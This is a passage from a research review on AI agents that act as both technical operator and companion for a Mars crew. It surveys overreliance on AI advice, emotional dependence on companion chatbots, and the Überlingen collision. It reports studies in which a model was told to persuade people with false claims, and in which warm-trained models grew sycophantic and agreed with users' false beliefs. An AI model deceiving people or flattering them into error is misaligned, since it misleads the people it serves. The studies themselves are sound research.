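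These percentages are probably higher than ordinary mistakes would produce. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and told it to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, even if that meant saying false things. A faulty operator would usually make mistakes without trying to persuade people of them. The questions were also hard to check, since people working alone got only about half of them right, no better than guessing. A crew member with access to the sensor data has more evidence to check an answer against.

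How much feedback a crew gets will depend on the fault. If the agent blames a pump and the temperature falls after the crew replaces it, they learn within minutes that the diagnosis was right. If it recommends replacing a filter before it clogs, they may never find out whether the advice was necessary. Ground control could sometimes tell them by reviewing the agent's decisions later, when the delay no longer matters. A crew that feels less connected to ground control would be less likely to ask for such reviews.

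### Whether warmth makes an agent less accurate

A friendly agent could cause bad decisions by giving worse advice or by making people more willing to follow bad advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined the first of these, the effect on the model, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite its 3,667 replies in a warmer style, instructing it to leave the facts unchanged. They then trained five models, ranging from a small open one to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. In one sample from an early version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a warm model answered a question about a patient's symptoms by saying it totally understood and praising the patient for seeking help before it suggested a diagnosis.

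The researchers compared the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 on the medical questions.

The gap was wider when the question included something personal. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The models tended to agree with such beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. When a user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points. A crew member could do both by telling the agent that he has had a miserable week and that he thinks a pump is failing, if the pump is actually working.

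Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so warmth, or something closely tied to it, seems to have caused the warm models' errors. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, with one exception, so an operator's developers could miss the problem if they relied on those tests.

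Telling a model to be warm, without training it to be, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. If a dual-role agent's warmth comes from instructions, engineers could perhaps remove it whenever the agent works on a fault. The crew would notice the change in tone, which may be a good thing.

The most advanced model in these tests was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the training method was simple. A developer who rewards warmth and accuracy together might avoid the trade-off, though Ibrahim and colleagues consider that an open question. The result doesn't show that a warm operator must be inaccurate, but it is a good reason to test the operator after every change to the companion's personality.

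### Whether warmth makes people follow wrong advice

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how a chatbot's warmth affects whether users agree with it. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Some people had a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the others had a neutral one. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones with the same facts, so any difference in agreement came from how people reacted to the style.

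People agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The estimate implies that someone who would accept a neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would accept a warm chatbot's about two-thirds of the time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 80%.

Warmth increased agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, although the result for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, rather than worse at spotting errors. It also did not significantly reduce the number of questions they got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer presumably chose another wrong one.

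Participants could check anything on the web. Of these, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person, especially on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly at all on whether the chatbot was right. A crew of four could easily include both someone who checks every answer and someone who checks none.

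Warmth's effects on the model and the user would multiply, because the chance that a crew acts on an error is the chance that the advice is wrong times the chance that the crew follows wrong advice. Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time and the crew follows half of the wrong advice. The crew then acts on an error in 5% of cases. If warmth adds 7.4 percentage points to the error rate and raises the share of wrong advice the crew follows to two-thirds, the result is nearly 12%. The two increases come from different tasks and models, so this only illustrates how modest effects can combine.

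#### A friendly manner and a personal bond

*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a theoretical paper on chatbots and mental illness, argues that an emotional relationship with a chatbot may be the strongest obstacle to judging its answers dispassionately. Experiments have mostly tested contact much shorter and shallower than a bond formed over a year, with mixed results.

Yazan and colleagues review several laboratory experiments on trusting AI advice too much. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that warmth did not increase people's acceptance of chatbots but did lower the risk they perceived. Cao and colleagues (2024) found that people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human. The last finding is the most relevant to a Mars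 crew, because the conjecture about a dual-role agent depends on whether affection would protect trust after a mistake. But people who forgive a chatbot's error may still not follow its next piece of advice.

Jones and colleagues found evidence both for and against the idea that liking an AI adviser makes people trust it more. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds, which suggests that a pleasant companion could also be persuasive on technical matters. But a good record helped one-line messages as well as conversations, with no significant difference between them on the main measure, so people may simply have learned that the adviser was usually right, without forming a relationship with it. They also liked the adviser less when it kept being wrong, so an adviser's accuracy can affect how much people like it, just as liking it can affect how accurate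 they think it is. Harmony's users grew fonder of it while trusting its answers less, which is another reason to doubt that affection leads to trust.

A direct test would need two groups who use the same operator for several weeks. One group would also talk to it every evening as a companion. Both groups would then receive the same wrong diagnoses, worded identically, and the researchers would count how often each group followed them. The researchers should also record what happens after the first error is discovered.

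### When an average hides the danger

Following an AI assistant's advice can be right for most faults but wrong for a few. Suppose nine in ten faults are familiar, and the assistant correctly diagnoses 95% of those but only 60% of novel ones, while a crew member correctly diagnoses 80% of each kind.

| Policy | Familiar faults | Novel faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crew member decides alone** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
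| **Always follow the assistant** | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| **Follow it only on familiar faults** | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |

A crew that always follows the AI's advice is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% of the time. A crew that follows it only on familiar faults is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5% of the time. Both do much better than the crew member's own judgement. But on novel faults, a crew that always follows the advice is wrong 40% of the time instead of 20%. This difference barely affects the average because novel faults are rare, but they may also be the most dangerous.

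The crew might not learn from experience to doubt the assistant. At 95% accuracy, the assistant has a 63% chance of correctly diagnosing nine familiar faults in a row. The crew would then have every reason to trust it when they met their first novel fault, just like the students whose adviser had always been right.

The better policy works only if the crew can recognise a novel fault. When they mistake a familiar fault for a novel one, their chance of diagnosing it correctly falls from 95% to 80%. Even if they catch every novel fault, they lose the two-point gain once they misjudge about 15% of the familiar ones (2 ÷ 13.5). If they misjudge more than that, they do worse on average than a crew that never questions the assistant, though they still do better on novel faults.

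*Who Should I Trust* (2023) builds on the same idea, comparing the person's chance of being right on a given task with the AI's. On a real spacecraft, nobody would know these chances precisely. The AI's chance of being right about novel faults would be the hardest to estimate, because engineers can't test an assistant on faults they haven't thought of. The crew's 80% chance could also fall if they got out of practice.

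### Trusting AI too little

People also reject good advice. In 1997, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between misuse, which is relying on automation that isn't reliable enough, and disuse, which is neglecting automation that is. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance.

In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants worked with a system that was right 80% of the time. They averaged 64% themselves, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice. They guessed that it got about 5.8 out of ten answers right and believed they could outperform it.

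This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, whose students accepted far too much AI advice. The format of the advice may explain part of the difference. Many older experiments gave people a label or a number, which is easy to ignore. In Jones's study, one-line messages also persuaded few people, while conversations persuaded many. A crew that talks to its operator would also receive advice through conversation.

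Trust often drops suddenly after an error, and *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of medical diagnosis, notes that it often doesn't fully recover, even when the system performs well again. Doctors and patients tolerate fewer errors from AI than from human physicians. Affection for a companion could help by keeping the crew willing to listen after a bad diagnosis.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

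A common proposal for reducing over-reliance on AI is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Techniques like this, which make people stop and think, are called cognitive forcing functions. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that they can reduce over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of them in AI-assisted writing, where people had to find errors in a plan and a draft. Most of the differences in over-reliance were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

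A persuasive conversation can still change people's minds after they have made a judgement. Jones's students all recorded an answer and a confidence rating before they met the adviser, yet many gave up answers they had been almost sure of. Hiding the AI's answer may work better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same tendency to go wrong when the model did. For a serious fault, one crew member could read the sensor data and write down a diagnosis while another consulted the operator.

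An operator can also state how confident it is. In their later experiment on uncertain spacecraft diagnoses, Dutta and colleagues compared rough verbal likelihoods with numerical ones accompanied by detailed reasons. People performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the numbers and reasons were particularly helpful in those cases. This is the most encouraging result for a spacecraft, provided the operator's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it reports 90% confidence in its diagnoses of novel faults but only 60% of those diagnoses are correct, it will mislead the crew.

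A general accuracy figure seems to help less. A study by He, Buijsman and colleagues used everyday analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy to people making loan decisions. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but people still didn't rely on the system appropriately. The researchers suspect that the participants overestimated their own ability. Learning that an assistant is right 91.5% of the time would not help the crew in the worked example either, because they need to know when it fails.

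The third remedy is practice with failures. In *To Err Is AI!*, people looked for errors in the system's reasoning, an exercise meant to teach them when to doubt it. Afterwards they relied on it less, even though they had already been relying on it too little. A crew that trains only on failures might do the same, so training probably needs a realistic mixture of right and wrong advice, with the correct answer given after each case, as it was for Jones's students.

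Independent information can help too. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people judged a trajectory with an AI that was always right at first but later only 60% of the time. Those who had more context about the trajectory were better at deciding when to agree with the AI. The equivalent on a Mars ship would be letting the crew see the raw measurements, which astronauts on the space station usually can't see.

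### From students to tired crews

The people in these experiments differ from astronauts. Jones's participants were psychology undergraduates averaging about 21 years old, and their conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute. Yazan's participants averaged 46, but they earned ten pence for each question they answered. The Daphne-AT laboratory participants were closer to a crew, since Josan and colleagues chose them from an "astronaut-like" population, but they were still novices.

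Training often reduces over-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?*, trained tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. In the skin study, wrong AI advice misled the lay participants but not the clinicians. However, expertise didn't protect the 220 physicians who read chest X-rays in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024). When the AI's explanations pointed to features of the image, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time if the AI was right but only 23.6% if it was wrong, according to DOTmed.

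Experts can also trust advice too little. In a study of educational decisions, they often rejected correct assistance, the International University of Monaco reports in *Congratulations to Dr. Safarov N. Camille and Dr. Gregory Gadzinski!* (2026). An astronaut may be an expert on one system and close to a novice on another, and so could trust the operator too little on the first and too much on the second. In HERA, trained crews' trust scores for Daphne-AT did not differ significantly from the students'.

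Fatigue probably makes over-reliance worse, but the evidence is indirect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when they were short of time or the explanations were very reassuring. In Jones's experiments, people who most enjoyed effortful thinking were best at resisting persuasion. A crew member who has slept badly for a month may be less willing to make that effort, whatever their training.

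Real danger would give a crew a stronger motive to check than ten pence. But the experiments made errors much more common than they would be on a ship. Yazan's chatbot was wrong half the time, and people still accepted many of its answers. A crew might see one serious error in a year, with no sign beforehand of which advice will be wrong.

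## Studies of emotional dependence on AI companions

An agent could harm a crew member who came to need its company, even if its technical advice was always right. Randomised trials on Earth suggest that a few weeks of short daily conversations with a warm chatbot make people slightly more attached to it, with little lasting effect on their loneliness. Stronger dependence appears mainly among people who chose to use companion apps, and it is hard to tell how much of it the apps caused. Some of those users grieve when a company changes or shuts down the app.

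### How researchers measure dependence

Hours of use and improvements in mood are poor measures of dependence. Someone can talk to a companion for an hour a day and hardly notice when it breaks down. A person can also feel better after every conversation and still be unable to manage without the companion.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) define emotional dependence as distress at separation from the chatbot and a sense of needing it, and score it from 1 to 5. They use a separate scale for problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. Most participants showed little of either, and average dependence after a week with the chatbot was 1.45.

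Other researchers use simpler questions. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* asked people each week how strongly they agreed that they felt attached to their AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked how sad people felt when conversations ended. They also used a distinction between liking an experience and wanting it, which comes from addiction research. The two usually rise and fall together, so a person who wants the AI more while liking it less may be starting to depend on it.

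Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of dependence in people's conversations with AI. They consider emotional reliance on an AI excessive when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgement, so affection for an AI alone does not count as a problem.

Self-reports can miss dependence because a crew member may not admit to needing the agent, and conversation transcripts don't show whether colleagues were available to talk to instead. Few studies have used the more direct test of taking the agent away for a while.

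### Two four-week trials

Fang's trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 981 people in nine groups use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, or to speak with either a neutral ChatGPT voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging one. Within each of these three conditions, some people chose their own topics, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

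The most companion-like conditions did not produce the most dependence. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those who typed. People assigned personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own, but were slightly lonelier. These effects are tiny on a five-point scale, and they faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day.

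Participants who used ChatGPT longer each day tended to be lonelier, have less contact with other people, and show more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers controlled for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. A troubled marriage, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

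Higher trust in ChatGPT correlated with greater dependence on it at the end of the month. Daily use also correlated with dependence, and the increase was steeper among people given impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. If the same were true of crews, keeping a dual-role agent off personal subjects would not prevent dependence, because crew members could develop it through technical conversations.

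Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's manner more precisely. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity, a technique called steering, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to extremely warm. The warm versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and attempts to build a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or British politics, and to use a model with or without access to earlier conversations.

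| Outcome, on a scale of 0–100 | Effect of a warm rather than a cold AI | Effect of emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeling understood** | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| **Relying on the AI between sessions** | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| **Comfort in sharing personal information** | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| **Intention to seek AI companionship in future** | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warm versions also left people about six points sadder when conversations ended. In every group this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. But people found the warm versions less engaging over time and came to like the cold ones better, so the warm versions' lead on engagement shrank from 11 points to four.

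At the end, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Some were probably just being polite, but the participants' odds of spending this extra time were twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once.

Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm AI, and the warmest version put people off. If a crew finds its agent too warm and engineers tone it down a little, the crew may therefore grow more attached to it.

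Almost a quarter of participants (23%) came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure includes anyone whose wanting rose and liking fell, however slightly, so chance alone would put many people in this group. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional subjects with a warm AI, one more will show the pattern than otherwise would.

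The warm versions neither improved nor harmed people's emotional or social health over the month. Emotional conversations left people marginally worse off than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Attachment therefore increased without lasting benefit or much harm.

In both trials, a typical participant talked to the AI for about two or three hours in total. A crew member who talked to a companion every evening could reach that amount within a week.

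### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The best evidence that AI companions are beneficial covers the shortest period. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes with an AI companion, another person or a chatbot they believed was a person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. The paper concludes that AI companions reduce loneliness, and De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) cite the work as causal evidence in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of a confusing question, but the results remained significant when they included these people.

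App reviews also suggest that AI companions can ease loneliness. Almost a fifth of the reviews of Replika, a popular companion app, mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, compared with 64% of the rest. But people whom Replika had made lonelier may have deleted it without writing a review.

The benefit is harder to find after several weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with a companion or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), chatting with the companion had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships with other people. A month later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. During the first two weeks, companion users also reported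 a growing desire to connect with other people.

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks of Fang's trial, but so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and a change of season could have caused both declines. Loneliness also fell among COSMIC's pilot users, but that pilot lacked such a comparison group too.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, who also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

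About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not companionship, and some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead. Even an AI assistant with no social role might therefore slightly reduce contact between crewmates. But the effect was small, and general mood and well-being did not change significantly. The participants also knew they had given up ChatGPT, and had agreed to do so for $40 a week, an offer that the most dependent users probably refused.

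The findings can be reconciled because a companion can comfort someone for the rest of the evening while slightly reducing how often they talk with other people that month. On a bad night in a small habitat, the comfort might be worth having.

Only one of these studies lasted anywhere near as long as a Mars mission. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the app most intensively at the start tended to use chatbots more for companionship at the second survey. At that point, the more engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

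These links are weak, and all three measurements came from the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which came first. People may turn to chatbots because they have few friends, rather than lose friends because they use chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out. Still, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI by the second survey, which suggests that many people can give up a companion app if they want to.

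### Signs of dependence in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated for research. They looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but harm appeared in only 12 histories (10.5%).

The 63% figure overstates the problem because the most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and asking a character about its life as a spy was enough to count. Serious signs were much more concentrated, with five histories containing 61% of all the messages that showed over-reliance. A crew's average score could similarly look reassuring while one member had a serious problem.

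One of the 14 behaviours is parasocial trust, which here means treating the AI's personal advice as credible, as one might treat a friend's. It coincided with harm 21 times, and in 11 of those cases the harm was dependency. One man asked a chatbot called Psychologist about his relationship with a girl he liked, found its advice useful and kept going back. Some users even let the AI decide whether their feelings were justified. This trust concerned personal problems and may or may not extend to technical advice.

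Supportive replies had mixed effects. One woman's chatbot acted as her romantic partner and answered her distress with affection, which Nguyen and colleagues think may have deepened her reliance on it. Another user's chatbot encouraged her to talk to other people about her problems, and she said doing so had helped. A third user, who found the conversations comforting, realised how lonely they had been. Supportive replies therefore don't have to foster dependence, and their effect may depend largely on whether the AI directs people towards others.

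Users were also upset when the AI's behaviour changed or fell short. The woman with the romantic companion missed the messages, gifts and poems it used to send, and felt it was losing interest in her. A man who told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful became angry when it responded by asking for his name.

None of this shows that over-reliance caused the harm. The harmful cases involved only 12 people, several of whom were already having a hard time. Some overlap between the behaviours and harms was inevitable, because "emotional dependence" is one of the 14 listed behaviours and "dependency" is one of the 35 listed harms. Many of the relationships were also brief. Half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had histories covering no more than a few hours.

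The seven college students interviewed in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) felt safe expressing their feelings to an AI because they could not hurt or burden it. Confiding in an AI could be valuable in a crew of four, where every other possible confidant is also a colleague and a neighbour, but it could equally mean that crewmates never learn what is troubling one another.

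### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the app without warning. De Freitas and colleagues examined 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day afterwards, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. In March the company let existing users return to the earlier version. Some users were clearly distressed, but the figures do not show how many, because upset users are more likely to post.

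In a survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn its loss at an average of 64 out of 100, lower than for a pet (75) but higher than for a car, a favourite app or a game character. The company's chief executive helped to recruit them through official forums, so they were probably keener on Replika than most users.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of changes, with 30 cases in which companies altered, restricted or closed an AI companion. It analyses about seven million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. When a typical change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress by about 6%. Stress then declined slowly. Suicidal language also seemed to increase, but that estimate is less certain.

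Loneliness and suicidal language rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a character or a kind of conversation, than when the service merely became less convenient. Oddly, these losses were also associated with more positive wording in posts about grief. This shows the limits of the measures, which came from automated classification of language in posts by a changing group of people, not from diagnoses.

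People can also mourn an assistant they use for work. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users described losing a friend. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a crew could also become attached to an AI operator that nobody designed as a companion.

People can feel a sense of loss even when an update improves their AI companion. De Freitas and colleagues asked users of AI companions to imagine different updates and rate how much they would mourn the original. The average was 14 out of 100 if nothing changed and 21 if the companion became better at understanding language. It rose to 40 if the companion became able to talk to thousands more people and fall in love with hundreds of them. A crew's agent would also talk to everyone on board, and a crew member who felt especially close to it might mind that more than its designers expect.

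*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users may recognise a companion by a few characteristic traits, and may conclude that the original has gone when an update changes several of them at once.

### Why a crew might be more or less at risk

Isolated crews may be at greater risk of dependence because they have fewer alternatives for company. Chen and Breazeal (2021), in *Toward Designing Social Human-Robot Interactions for Deep Space Exploration*, argue that isolation and stress are likely to increase astronauts' need for social robots. People who gave up ChatGPT in Zhao's experiment could go out and meet friends, whereas someone on the way to Mars has perhaps three colleagues and some delayed messages from home, and a quarrel could leave them with even fewer people to talk to.

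A crew would also live with the agent for far longer than any participant in a controlled trial. Longer exposure doesn't necessarily increase attachment, since the appeal of Kirk's warm chatbots faded. But sadness at parting was still rising when that trial ended, and nobody knows when it would have levelled off.

The third argument applies specifically to a dual-role agent. People who worry about using a companion app too much can delete it, as many Character.AI users did, but a crew member can't delete an agent they have to ask about the water recycler every morning. Each technical question is also an opportunity to stay and chat, and the agent's technical help would give the crew member good reasons to be grateful to it.

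Crews might be at lower risk than typical users of companion apps, because space agencies select people who cope well with isolation, whereas the apps attract many people who are already lonely. But in Fang's trial, people who tended to avoid their own emotions were more likely to become lonely, and selection that favors composure could admit some of these people.

Training could teach astronauts to recognise the early signs of dependence, although none of the studies above tested this. Astronauts would also have demanding work and a shared purpose, which many heavy users of companion apps may lack. Their crewmates, the highest-rated source of support in analog missions, could help and would probably notice if someone stopped coming to dinner.

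Most members of a carefully selected crew would probably not become dependent. But the signs of over-reliance in Nguyen's data were concentrated in a few people, and a crew of four cannot easily spare or replace anyone, so the chance that at least one person becomes dependent matters more than the average. We can't estimate that chance from existing studies, because none followed people like astronauts or people who were unable to leave.

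### An update, memory loss or shutdown in mid-mission

If engineers on Earth discovered that the agent misdiagnoses coolant leaks, they might send a corrected version. The correction might also change the agent's manner, and a crew member attached to it might feel that a friend had been replaced. A company on Earth could offer its users the old version again, but ground control could not safely restore a version that misdiagnoses leaks.

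If the robot's operator and companion roles had separate identities and ran on separate software, engineers could repair the operator without changing the companion. Chen and Breazeal expect that limited space may force several robot roles to share one body, but they leave open whether the robot should keep the same name, memory and personality in every role or have a different identity for each. It is also unclear whether a crew would think of two characters in one machine as separate.

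Users may find a companion's memory loss less disturbing than a change in its personality. De Freitas and colleagues cite research finding that people judged whether someone was still the same person more by their moral character and personality than by their memories. In Kirk's trial, a model with memory produced little more attachment than one without, but that memory held at most four weeks of short conversations. After a year of use, a companion that no longer knew about a crew member's divorce might seem like a stranger. Users of the app Chai objected when it limited visible chat history to 14 days, because they wanted to revisit and resume older conversations.

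A shutdown would be the hardest case, since the crew would lose its companion and its operator together. The crew could prepare if ground control planned the shutdown to save power or inspect the software, but a computer failure would come without warning, and the person most upset by the loss might also have to diagnose the next fault by hand.

Losing the agent might not be wholly bad. People in Zhao's experiment turned to one another when they had no AI to ask, and a crew that got on well might do the same. This would be harder for a crew whose members had been drifting apart for months while each relied on the agent for company.

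### Safeguards that researchers have tested on users

A less affectionate agent is the safeguard with the best evidence. In Kirk's randomised trial, the cold versions produced less attachment than the warm ones, were rated just as helpful, and became more appealing over the month. A slightly warm agent would be a poor compromise, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth. Restricting the model's memory did little to reduce attachment.

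Crews could also take regular breaks from the AI. Zhao's participants were less lonely after two weeks without AI, but the experiment did not test whether breaks prevent dependence. A crew could switch off the agent's social functions for two weeks and keep the technical ones if the developers had made them separable.

Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended. The warning helped the most attached people most. Still, many of the 58 users in a study by Banks described losing a companion called Soulmate as a kind of death, even though its developer had announced the closure about a week ahead.

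The option to go back also reduced mourning when De Freitas and colleagues asked users to imagine that their companion had turned cold. The average mourning score was 39 out of 100 with the option and 51 without it. Among people told that nothing had changed, however, the option raised the score from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

The evidence for practical help, such as a copy of past conversations or continued access to the old version, is weaker. In the Reddit data, loneliness rose more after changes that came without such help. Companies that offer it may also handle changes better in other ways, so the help itself may not explain the difference. A spacecraft could at least carry a backup of the companion's memory.

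Software might also detect dependence early. Nguyen and colleagues tested openly available language models that can run on a local computer, as a spacecraft would require. For 12 of the 14 signs of over-reliance, at least one setup worked satisfactorily, though the best setup varied by sign. Every setup missed the other two, compulsive return and feeling no need to talk to anyone else, which are among the most important signs of dependence. These two were also the rarest in the data, with six examples in total, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model could learn to spot them.

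False alarms would be a problem too. In the tests, one message in five contained the behaviour in question, but in the real conversations parasocial trust appeared in fewer than one in 60. If a detector caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, 92% of its alarms would be correct in the tests, but only about 42% in real conversations. A crew member might accept a few mistaken questions about their state of mind, or might stop confiding in the agent.

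## Accidents, rules and interviews: who has the final say

A crew may reject a dual-role agent's advice, or ground control may object to advice the crew has already accepted. When the crew and ground control disagree, each may expect the agent to follow its wishes, and a crew member arguing with another may claim the agent as an ally. No published study appears to have tested these conflicts with a dual-role agent. The evidence comes from older automation, an early space station and people who fly in space or prepare others to do so.

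### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft, alerts the pilots to them and, if the danger grows, advises the pilots to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets advice to climb and the other to descend.

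A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both flights. One controller was working there alone, at two workstations, while his colleague rested. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reported in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that maintenance had disabled a visual warning on his radar and that his telephone lines were out of order. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to him. The Zurich controller was occupied with a delayed Airbus and noticed the conflict late.

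| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **50** | TCAS alerts both crews to the traffic |
| **43** | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| **36** | The Tupolev starts to descend; TCAS advises its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| **34** | The Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| **29** | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
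| **13** | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| **8** | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| **0** | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

A copilot with no official duties on the flight was sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots. He pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot mentioned the advice again eight seconds before the collision, and again nobody acted on it. The controller didn't know about the TCAS advice. He thought he had solved the problem and had gone back to the Airbus.

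The BFU listed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS as the immediate causes. It also blamed the night staffing in Zurich and contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice but described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew's TCAS course had included no simulator practice. The investigators believed the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

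### The rule adopted afterwards

Under training guidance dating from 1997, pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (2002), reminded governments of this in a letter two months after the collision. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that the letter was also a response to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001. There, too, a controller's instruction had conflicted with TCAS's advice, and pilots had manoeuvred against that advice.

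Under the revised rule in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), pilots must follow the advice immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from it if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence. They must tell the controller as soon as they can. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report that they are returning to their earlier clearance.

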